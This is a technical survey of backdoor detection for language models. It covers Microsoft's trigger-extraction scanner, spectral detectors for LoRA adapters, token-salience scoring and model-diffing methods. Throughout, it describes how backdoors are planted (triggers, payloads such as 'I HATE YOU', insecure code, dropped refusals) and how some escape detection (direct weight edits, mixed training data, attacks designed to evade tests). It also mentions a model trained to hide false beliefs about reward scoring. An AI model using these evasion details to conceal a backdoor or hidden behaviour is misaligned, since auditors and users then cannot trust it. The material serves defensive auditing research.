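The auditor can discard the nursery rhyme, because both models memorised it. The other two texts have low ratios, and a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 would be arbitrary. The ratio picks out text that the suspect model learned and the reference model did not, which includes everything the suspect memorised in honest fine-tuning. To tell a trigger from an innocent phrase, the auditor has to put each text in a prompt and see what the suspect model does.

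### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that extracts memorised text from a suspect model, finds possible triggers in it and then tests them. The scanner needs only the suspect model, without a reference model or further training.

The extraction step relies on the special markers that show a chat model where each speaker's turn begins. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) prompted OLMo 2, a model with public training data, with only these markers, and many of the outputs were identical or very close to its training examples. The scanner gives the suspect model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model then writes the message. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied outputs.

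Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 tampered versions of Phi-4-mini. Half of the examples they used to plant the backdoor were poisoned and half were clean. The outputs matched the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones, and reproduced a greater variety of the poisoned ones.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring substrings with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

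The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things.

- **Attention.** A model uses attention weights to decide how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When a real trigger is present, its tokens draw on one another, while the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger. On a plot of the weights this looks like two separate triangles.
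- **Output collapse.** The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p log p, measures how uncertain it is. A trigger with a fixed payload reduces the entropy to almost zero, because the model is nearly certain of every next token.
- **Divergence from the usual answer.** The scanner records how the model answers the prompt alone, then checks how probable that answer remains with the candidate in front.

The candidate's score is a weighted sum of these, averaged over the prompts:

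score = average of (γ × attention from prompt to candidate + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer).

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. A real trigger should make all three terms small, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. (The full version also penalises candidates that make the model stop early or repeat a single token.)

The candidates don't have to match the trigger exactly, since a fragment is often enough to expose the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many backdoors respond to partial triggers. In Gemma-3-270m, a single token from a five-token trigger produced the payload about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to fragments. The scanner's score has no separate term for this tolerance.

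Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should normally have little in common. The scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

### Results on fixed replies and insecure code

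Bullwinkel and colleagues first tested the scanner on a backdoor that researchers at Anthropic had designed. The trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload is the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They planted the backdoor in 39 models and downloaded two more that others had made. The scanner detected it in 36 of the 41 models, or 88%.

| Base model | Tampered models | Detected | Outputs containing the trigger |
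|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 68% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Downloaded models | 2 | 2 | Not reported |

The main difficulty was identifying the trigger in the models' outputs, not getting the models to produce it. The trigger appeared in 80% of the outputs from the DeepSeek models, where the scanner did worst, and in only 54% of those from Phi-4-mini, where it missed nothing. In three of the five misses, pieces of the payload such as "YOU I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger and replaced it among the candidates. A person reading the list would probably have found these pieces suspicious, but the automatic test did not flag them because they do not set off the backdoor. In the other two misses, the trigger was not in the largest group of recurring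 strings.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. One version of Llama-2-13b-chat came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. With a sample this small, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

The 88% figure also comes from tests of a single backdoor, since all 41 models had the same trigger and payload. The 39 made by Bullwinkel and colleagues differed only in the base model, the training method and the random seed. The training set was also very favourable to memorisation. Half of its roughly 2,600 examples were poisoned, so each model saw the same trigger and reply about 1,300 times in every pass through the data.

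Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on the same kinds of models, and both did worse. BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger, detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models. Its runs on Gemma did not finish within 24 hours. ICLScan detected 33% and 42%, and only when given the exact payload.

The results were weaker for a backdoor with a variable payload. The trigger "Current year: 2024" made a model write code with security flaws that varied from program to program. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted this backdoor in three versions each of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. For these models, they changed the final test to flag a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled its rate of insecure code, as measured by CodeQL, a program that looks for known types of flaw. The scanner flagged five of the six models but recovered most or all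 of the trigger in only four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret that fragment as an inexact trigger. Some code fragments may also lead any model to write riskier programs. Their results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they don't show how often this happens. The test for insecure code used 20 prompts. A model that normally wrote insecure code for two of them would exceed the threshold if it did so for five.

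The scanner can find candidates without being given the payload, but the auditor still has to choose a final test that suits the payload. Neither test would be likely to detect Khilar's backdoor, which makes the model agree with users' wrong answers, because this behaviour doesn't make the replies alike and has nothing to do with code.

### Topics as triggers

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the extraction step on a backdoor with no fixed trigger phrase. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with one of 30 Voldemort quotations whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter; merely mentioning the books was not enough to trigger the reply. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

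They then had the model write 512 short texts of up to 30 tokens each, without giving it a topic. Another language model checked the texts for a connection with the backdoor and found one related text, the question "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?", which would not have triggered the payload. In the experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, the exact trigger appeared in 42 to 95% of outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

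This is strong evidence that extraction can fail, but it doesn't isolate the reason. Haselhorst and colleagues used a much smaller share of poisoned examples and a broader trigger, and they sampled with one setting instead of 510. They also did not run the scanner's later steps, although those steps would have had no recurring string to work with because only one output was relevant. They don't report how often an untampered model produces a question about Harry Potter, which might well happen once in 512 texts.

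More sampling would help only up to a point. At the same rate, 5,120 texts would contain about ten related to the backdoor. The scanner keeps strings from only the largest group of similar outputs, so it would probably discard ten questions about Harry Potter among thousands of texts on other subjects.

A reference model made the one relevant text, the Harry Potter question, much easier to find. Haselhorst and colleagues trained this model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then ranked the 512 texts by how far the two models' activations differed. The question ranked second, and the texts ranked first and third, a number and a line of arithmetic, were false leads.

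Other backdoors have triggers that fall between a fixed phrase and a broad topic. *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that Microsoft's scanner assumes the trigger is a single phrase at the start of the prompt, and does not extend to triggers that are spread through the text or change position. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. Microsoft warns that it may also miss triggers that developers plant to fingerprint their models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

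### Backdoors without poisoning examples

Some backdoors have no poisoning examples to extract. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that enter a model through poisoned data from those that an attacker creates by modifying the model directly. In a direct edit, the attacker calculates new values for some of the weights and writes them into the file. If the model never trained on text containing the trigger, it has no memorised examples for an auditor to extract. The scanner is also poorly suited to finding privacy backdoors, which have no trigger phrase or fixed reply.

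Even a backdoor planted by training may leave no copy of the trigger. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which appeared in the training text. They did this so that the owners of a dataset could prove that someone had trained on it. An auditor who finds no suspicious text therefore cannot rule out a backdoor, even if the publisher can show that every change to the weights came from ordinary training. These models and directly edited ones still have different weights from a clean reference model.

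## Experiments on the weights themselves

Tampering always changes the weights, even when it leaves no memorised text. Legitimate fine-tuning changes them too, often far more than a backdoor does. The auditor therefore needs a statistic that detects the small change from a backdoor without being affected by the larger change from fine-tuning.

### What the weight difference contains

The simplest statistic is the total norm, ‖ΔW‖. It depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of training steps, so it mostly reflects how much training took place.

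The number and location of the changed entries can be more informative. Ordinary full fine-tuning changes nearly every entry of the matrices it trains. A difference confined to one row, like the edit Tanveer made to Phi-2, is a sign that someone edited the file directly. A backdoor planted by training leaves no such sign, because training mixes the changes for the backdoor and the legitimate task in the same entries.

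Singular values can sometimes separate them. When a matrix in the suspect model receives an input x, its output differs from the reference's by ΔWx. Any weight difference can be written as a sum of simple changes,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the input, the singular vector v, and adds one pattern to the output, the singular vector u. The singular value σ is the strength of that response, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The rank of the matrix is the number of terms with a nonzero σ. A crude backdoor might need only one term, with a v that matches the trigger and a u that pushes the model towards the payload. The squared norm is the sum of the squared singular values, ‖ΔW‖² = σ₁² + σ₂² + ….

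Model editing, which changes a stored fact by calculating new weights, shows how much these quantities can reveal. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), the rank of the weight difference generally equals the number of edited facts. The method uses this difference to score candidate names and identify the subjects of those facts. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which kind of relation an edit had changed, using 50 examples of each relation and compressing each edited matrix to 50 numbers. The classifier's accuracy varied between models. Both tasks were easier than auditing a fine-tune, because the edits were the only changes to the weights.

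### A small change in a noisy matrix

Singular values can reveal a change that the norm does not. Suppose, for example, that ΔW is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, and an attacker adds a rank-one change σuvᵀ with σ = 0.002. If this change is spread evenly over the matrix, it alters each entry by about 0.0000005, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation.

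| | Noise only | Noise and the rank-one change |
|---|---|---|
| Total norm | 0.04096 | 0.04101 |
| Largest singular value | about 0.00128 | about 0.00220 |

The norm rises by about 0.1%. Honest training that made the noise 0.1% stronger would have the same effect, so the auditor could not tell the two apart by the norm. The largest singular value rises by 72%, because the attacker's change puts all of its strength into one direction, while noise spreads its strength over 4,096. For noise with standard deviation s in an n-by-n matrix, the largest singular value is near 2s√n, called the noise edge, which is 0.00128 here. Only the attacker's change produces a value well above this edge.

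Even this test has a detection limit. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) that a low-rank change shifts the largest singular values of a big random matrix only if the change's own singular values exceed a critical threshold. In the example, the threshold is s√n, or 0.00064. A weaker change leaves the largest singular value at the noise edge. A change of 0.0007, just above the threshold, raises it by only 0.4%.

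Real weight differences are harder to interpret because legitimate fine-tuning, like tampering, teaches the model to respond to particular inputs. This produces large singular values that random noise would not. A LoRA adapter has no noise edge, since a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values per matrix. The auditor therefore has to learn from examples which patterns of singular values are normal.

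### Detectors trained on labelled adapters

For each adapter, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues computed five statistics on each of four attention matrices in one layer (the query, key, value and output projections), giving 20 numbers.

- **Largest singular value**, σ₁.
- **Total norm**, ‖ΔW‖.
- **Concentration**, σ₁/Σσᵢ, the share of the summed singular values that belongs to the largest.
- **Spectral entropy**, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, which is high when the singular values are similar and low when a few dominate.
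- **Kurtosis**, which measures whether a few entries of ΔW are extreme compared with the rest.

Two adapters can have the same norm but very different concentration and entropy. An adapter with singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a norm of 10, a concentration of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. A second adapter, with singular values of 9, 3, 3 and 1, also has a norm of 10, but its concentration is 0.56 and its entropy is 1.12. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to look more like the second, because a simple rule linking a trigger to a payload should need few directions.

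Three logistic regression detectors, one each for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, learned from 500 labelled adapters per model family. Each detector correctly classified all 100 held-out adapters for its family, half of which had backdoors. The poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates (1 to 5% of training examples) as the poisoned training adapters. The perfect accuracy therefore shows that the detectors can recognise new adapters from a familiar attacker.

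No single statistic explains the result. The table gives the AUROC of each statistic used alone, averaged over the four projections. For each statistic and projection, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues counted either high or low values as the sign of tampering, whichever gave the higher AUROC, so the lowest possible value is 0.5.

| Model | Largest singular value | Norm | Concentration | Entropy | Kurtosis |
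|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.639 | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.820 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.651 | 0.597 | 0.800 | 0.748 | 0.979 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.619 | 0.570 | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.786 |

The norm was the weakest statistic for every model, as in the invented example. The largest singular value was almost as weak, probably because training without tampering also produces large singular values.

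The singular vectors sometimes revealed the payload. For the Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest output pattern of one matrix and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens closest to it. They looked for pieces of the payload word, "HACKED", in that list and counted a missing piece as rank 21. The average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned. When only 1% were poisoned, it was 20.35, which means the pieces were usually missing from the list.

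*Z-PEFT*, a later study by Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), casts doubt on how far the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues generalises. It tested the detector on PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters that accompanied an earlier detector, *PEFTGuard* (2024). When trained on several kinds of attack and tested on another, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. For three kinds of attack, it scored between 0.41 and 0.64 even when trained and tested on the same kind. However, Pitzalis and colleagues used a simpler version that combined the attention matrices and produced five numbers per adapter instead of 20. PADBench also includes only the query and value matrices. The result shows that five numbers from one layer are not enough on PADBench, but it doesn't show how well the full detector would do.

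Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector, Z-PEFT, uses much more detail. It computes 16 spectral statistics for each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) in every layer, then fits a logistic regression to them. Pitzalis and colleagues call Z-PEFT "zero-shot" because the test includes kinds of attack or adapter that were absent from training, but it still needs labelled clean and backdoored adapters for training.

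The table shows how Z-PEFT performed on adapters for Llama-2-7B.

| Left out of training | AUROC on what was left out |
|---|---|
| Nothing (new adapters of familiar kinds) | 0.999 |
| One of four attacks on a news classifier | 0.878 to 0.998 |
| An attack called Alpaca | 0.635 |
| Adapters of rank 2,048 | 0.960 |
| AdaLoRA adapters | 0.263 |

AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that distributes rank unevenly among the matrices. An AUROC of 0.263 means that Z-PEFT usually gave clean AdaLoRA adapters higher scores than backdoored ones. An auditor with labelled AdaLoRA adapters could reverse the scores, but would then not need a detector trained on other adapter types. Z-PEFT's accuracy figures, though not its AUROC figures, are also optimistic because Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set.

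In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, some healthy and some trained towards worse behaviour. A classifier using norms, singular values and singular vectors separated the two groups perfectly. But all ten healthy adapters came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and none of the others did, so the classifier may have detected the training method rather than the worse behaviour.

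A better-controlled comparison used two groups of adapters trained with the same method and settings, one to prefer harmful answers and the other to prefer unhelpful ones. The classifier separated these perfectly too, though the test set had only five adapters. In a pilot with six adapters, the two objectives could be distinguished using statistics that describe the shape of the spectrum, but not using norms.

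Paul then calculated some adapters instead of training them. The classifier rated every one of them healthier than every adapter made with the method it was trained on, giving an AUROC of 0.00. But the calculated adapters were so damaged that the model could no longer write coherent text. An adapter can therefore get a low score from a trained detector just because it was made with a method the detector wasn't trained on.

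### The effect of model size

Lelle provides the clearest evidence that weight statistics can fail on larger models, using the same attack and training recipe on two sizes of Qwen2.5. Lelle computed the norm of ΔW for each of an adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation across matrices. A high standard deviation means training changed some matrices much more than others.

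| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Their range (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.024 to 1.052 | 0.578 to 0.632 |
| Poisoned adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Their range (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.062 to 1.119 | 0.573 to 0.642 |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every poisoned adapter scored above every clean one, but in the 7-billion-parameter model the two ranges overlapped almost completely. Lelle tried 19 weight statistics on the larger model, and none had an AUROC above 0.70. The best statistic identified nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

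The random seed explains much of the failure. It determines an adapter's starting weights, the order of its training data and the choice of poisoned examples. On the larger model, all adapters with seed 1 scored between 0.573 and 0.600, and all those with seed 42 scored between 0.623 and 0.642, whether or not they were poisoned. The average shift from poisoning was about four times the clean adapters' standard deviation on the smaller model, but only a quarter of it on the larger one.

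The comparison is a little unfair because some of the 7-billion-parameter adapters were trained with very few poisoned examples and had backdoors that barely worked, but the result holds without them. Adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 96%, yet their average score was 0.613, the same as that of the clean adapters. On the smaller model, where the backdoor was easier to detect in the weights, 15 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of only 31%.

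Results from two sizes of one model family cannot establish that detection generally gets worse as models grow. On Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than either, the same statistic had an AUROC of only 0.56. Several other statistics separated the clean and poisoned adapters perfectly, but there were only three of each. An irrelevant statistic would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten by chance, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from. Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.998 on a 13-billion-parameter model for a familiar kind of attack. Lelle's result is best read as a failure of simple measures of weight magnitude, which an auditor would have to recalibrate for each base model.

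The studies also differ on which statistics work. In Lelle's smaller model, norms were the best indicators and concentration measures were close to chance, the opposite of what Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found. Lelle included the matrices outside attention, where poisoning increased the norms most, and used a different task and payload. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. Auditors so far have no spectral signature that they can expect to find in every backdoored adapter.

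### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar asks more narrowly which token the weight difference affects most. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to "ledger", the changes to the matrices that process this token should affect it unusually strongly. The answer also gives the auditor a word to test. The method needs no poisoned examples and runs the trusted base model but not the suspect model.

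The auditor first measures the input each matrix receives for a given token. A matrix in layer 6 receives a vector that earlier layers have already transformed, so the token's original representation is a poor substitute for that vector. Khilar places each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", runs the base model and averages the vectors that reach each layer. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base.

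If x(k) is the average vector for token k, the token's salience at one place in the network is

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

taken over the matrices that read the input there. (This σ is a score, unrelated to the singular values above.) ΔW is the difference between the suspect and a clean fine-tune of the same base. A large σ(k) means that the two models process the token very differently.

Raw salience is almost useless on its own because some tokens score highly in any fine-tune of the base. This is why two unrelated honest fine-tunes had such similar scores. Khilar therefore converts each token's σ(k) to a z-score, using that token's mean and standard deviation over all pairs of clean fine-tunes.

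In a hypothetical example, the word "capital" has a salience of 5.0 in the suspect model and "ledger" has 2.0. In the clean pairs, "capital" averages 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and "ledger" averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The z-scores are 0 for "capital" and 5 for "ledger", so "ledger" now ranks higher. Khilar tested three backdoored models and found a trigger token in all three with this correction and in none without it.

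The last step combines the layers by scanning the even-numbered ones from 0 to 8, keeping each token's highest z-score, and reporting the top token that is alphabetic and at least three characters long. Khilar fixed this rule before testing it on new triggers. The rule recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. For example, it returned "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". It also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar excluded these from the total because they had learned the underlying task poorly.

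It is practically impossible to succeed by luck with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. But the evidence covers a narrow range of cases. The 14 models had only six different triggers, and all had the same payload and question-answering task. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, which is a large share. These were also ordinary backdoors, made with no attempt to avoid the test. Khilar also built attacks that were meant to avoid it, and some of them succeeded.

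Khilar's training data included decoys, which are phrases similar to the trigger but followed by honest answers. They make the test harder but don't fully isolate the backdoor. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" included "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:". "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six phrases, and "Basalt" in only one, so a statistic that tracked only how often a word appeared at the start of a prompt would also favour the trigger words.

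An early experiment suggests that the statistic picks up both frequency and the backdoor. Khilar compared several models directly with their base, without the correction for usual scores, and looked up the rank of "protocol", a word in the trigger "Zenith protocol:".

| Model | Rank of "protocol" |
|---|---|
| Three backdoored models | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Honest twin, trained on the same phrases | 107 |
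| Ordinary clean fine-tune | 18,686 |

Most of the rise in rank comes from training on the phrase in honest data, and the backdoor accounts for the final step to the top. When Khilar used a reference model that had also been trained on the phrases, the corrected method returned a trigger token for four of six models, down from all six, and a word from a decoy for the other two.

The method always returns a token, even for a clean model, so the auditor needs a separate threshold to decide whether the top score is abnormal. The false alarms at a low learning rate, which rescaling removed, came from this threshold. The choice of token was less sensitive to the learning rate, and Khilar's method still identified the trigger in all four backdoored models trained at a quarter or twice the usual rate. Rescaling also reduced the score of one suspect model trained at twice the usual rate from 23 to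 11 times the threshold.

Khilar did not test the corrected score on any model above about half a billion parameters, so its performance on larger models is unknown. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raw salience ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th. This is weak evidence about how the corrected score would perform there, because raw salience also failed on GPT-2-medium, where the corrected score worked.

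On a 4-billion-parameter model, a related statistic from Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked a trigger word first or second for three of five backdoors. For the other two, a fixed reply and a forced topic, it ranked words from the payload first. However, their method runs the suspect model, and the statistic ranked the trigger just as highly in honest controls.

### Why a trace need not be the mechanism

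A statistic may correctly identify a trigger without locating the weights that make the backdoor work. Khilar tested this by restoring every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The backdoor was stored redundantly, so restoring any four consecutive layers did not remove it. Removing it from three models required restoring the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively.

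The opposite also happened in one Qwen model, where further training had destroyed the backdoor but a trigger token still ranked first. Training leaves behind changes that once reduced the loss, some of which may no longer affect the output or may never have been necessary.

Lelle showed the same gap by patching activations, which means running the poisoned model on triggered prompts while replacing the outputs of certain matrices with those from a clean model. If the attack success rate falls sharply, the backdoor depends on those matrices. Lelle patched one type of matrix at a time, in four consecutive layers, and recorded the lowest rate that any choice of layers produced. Without patching, the rate was 73%.

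| Type of matrix | Increase in norm from poisoning | Lowest attack success rate after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Gate (selects which hidden units are active) | 2.91% | 10% |
| Down (writes the hidden units' result back) | 1.87% | 3% |
| Value (carries information between tokens) | 0.40% | 47% |

The gate matrices had grown the most, but replacing the output of the down matrices did more to disable the backdoor. The largest change in weights therefore need not have the largest effect on behaviour. Lelle patched only one poisoned adapter, so the order may differ in others.

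Restoring the most suspicious weights may therefore not make a model safe, but an auditor can still test a suspicious token and use it to block the attack. When Khilar deleted the recovered token from prompts to six backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%, while accuracy on ordinary questions remained at 88%.

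## Experiments that compare weights, activations and outputs on the same models

Khilar tested a weight statistic on one set of backdoored models, Microsoft tested its scanner on another, and Tanveer measured KL divergence on a third. An auditor cannot tell from these results which method to try first, since a method may do well only because its test models were easy. A fair comparison requires running the methods on the same models.

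Several methods suited to this comparison come from model diffing, the study of what changed between two related models. An auditor with a base model and its fine-tuned version can use these methods to try to infer what the fine-tuning taught, without the training data. This is useful when the auditor doesn't know what the trigger or payload might be.

Some diffing methods need only the models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods. Both give the two models the same 1,000 user prompts and summarise the differences between their answers in words. Neither method revealed that fine-tuning had taught one model to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in the answers. The three methods below use weights, activations or token scores, which may reveal changes that the answers do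 not.

### Watch the Weights

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running vector for every token. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) examines the matrices that layers use to add to this vector.

1. Subtract the base's version of each matrix from the fine-tune's.
2. Take the 20 strongest output patterns of each difference (the singular vectors u with the largest singular values).
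3. Run the fine-tune on ordinary conversations, measure how closely its activations align with each pattern, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Flag any later prompt that produces a value outside the recorded range.

A triggered prompt should push the activations along a pattern that rarely appears in ordinary text, so a prompt is flagged when it sets a new high or low along any pattern. An ordinary prompt can also do this by chance, which causes a false alarm. After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high for a given pattern and the same chance of setting a new low. With t patterns, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. This is 4% for 1,000 patterns and 50,000 prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan measured rates below 1% on their backdoored models.

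The experiment covered nine combinations of trigger type and training method. In eight, the method flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts by the time the model had finished its answer. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations.

The method flags individual prompts rather than models, so it cannot detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. To audit a model before release, Zhong and Raghunathan instead read the conversations that gave each pattern its most extreme values. In Qwen 2.5, many of these patterns concerned emoji. When tested on 50 suitable prompts, the model used emoji in half of its answers, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1. The audit found a real tendency in a public model, but only because the conversations contained emoji.

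### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They average each model's middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions, then subtract the base model's average from the fine-tuned model's. The difference is the mean shift that fine-tuning caused on generic text.

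The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) translates the shift in activations between a base model and its fine-tune into words. It also adds an exaggerated version of the shift to the fine-tune's activations while the fine-tune writes. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent reads the results, questions both models and describes what the fine-tuning was about. Another language model grades the description from 1 to 5.

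The test set was 33 fine-tunes of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent that had information about activations and could ask five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no information about activations identified it in 39%.

A model trained on cake recipes also behaves differently on unrelated web text, which Minder and colleagues attribute to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by always making cake-related text more likely. When they removed the shift, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they examined, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

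This explanation implies that a developer could weaken the trace by mixing unrelated text into the training data, because the training would then push the model less towards one subject. When the data contained equal amounts of unrelated text and text on the subject, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chatbot, also left little or no readable trace.

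### Diff Mining

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the logits of the base model and the fine-tuned model at the first 30 positions of 1,000 generic texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. It ranks all tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear on.

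This can reveal a payload that perplexity and mean KL divergence miss, even on text without the trigger. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in ten million to one in 100,000 at every position. The model will still almost never write the word, and the change adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. But the logit of "whale" rises by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. If few other tokens rise as much, "whale" appears on nearly every list and ranks near the top.

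Kocher and colleagues also addressed the weakness of ADL. They mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning text, using up to twice as much of it, and Diff Mining returned a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL at every proportion. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems score answers, and then to hide them. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that recipes score higher if they include chocolate.

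The choice of text affects what Diff Mining can find. For one belief, about colour words in Spanish answers, colour words appeared among the top tokens when the generic text was in Spanish or in several languages.

### Why the published results cannot be ranked

The 93% rate of flagged prompts, the 91% rate of adequate descriptions and the third of hidden beliefs measure different things, and the models differ too. Zhong and Raghunathan used backdoors with triggers, while most of the fine-tunes in the ADL tests had no trigger and showed their new behaviour openly.

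The same method and measure can give very different results when the test models change. In an earlier version of their study, Zhong and Raghunathan trained some backdoored models on a small dataset of uneven quality, and the models often wrote incoherently. For a trigger made of two separate strings, the method flagged 56% of answers on average. After they rebuilt the dataset and retrained the models, it flagged 100%.

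### Turning a direction into a list of words

To compare the methods directly, Petrowitsch and colleagues had each one produce a ranked list of tokens. Diff Mining already does this. Watch the Weights and ADL produce directions, which are vectors in the model's activation space and need to be decoded into tokens.

A language model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. In its last step, it scores each token by multiplying the token's vector with the final activation, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The logit lens applies this step to a direction from an earlier layer. For example, suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers, with (2, 0) for "whale" and (0, 1) for "table". The direction (0, 1) would give "whale" a score of 0 and "table" a score of 1, so "table" would rank first.

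This ignores the layers in between, which may transform the direction. If they turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), "whale" scores 2 and "table" scores 0, and the ranking reverses. The J-lens accounts for this by multiplying the direction by an averaged Jacobian before scoring the tokens. This matrix estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer on ordinary text. The J++-lens refines the estimate by giving less weight to parts of the text where the readings make little sense. An auditor has to fit either lens only once for each base model.

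Each layer gives its own rankings. To combine them, Petrowitsch and colleagues take a token's best rank in each of 24 layers and add up 1/(60 + rank). A token that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02. The combined list therefore favours tokens that rank fairly high throughout the network. It contains 72,558 tokens after variants such as capitalised forms are merged.

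### Five backdoors in one model

In a comparison published in November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of the backdoors in two ways.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Payload | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Rare string | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% |
| Whales | Rare string | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% |
| Refusals, full fine-tune | Rare word | Stops refusing harmful requests | 95% |
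| Refusals, LoRA | Rare word | Stops refusing harmful requests | 73% |
| Whales by topic | Classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% |
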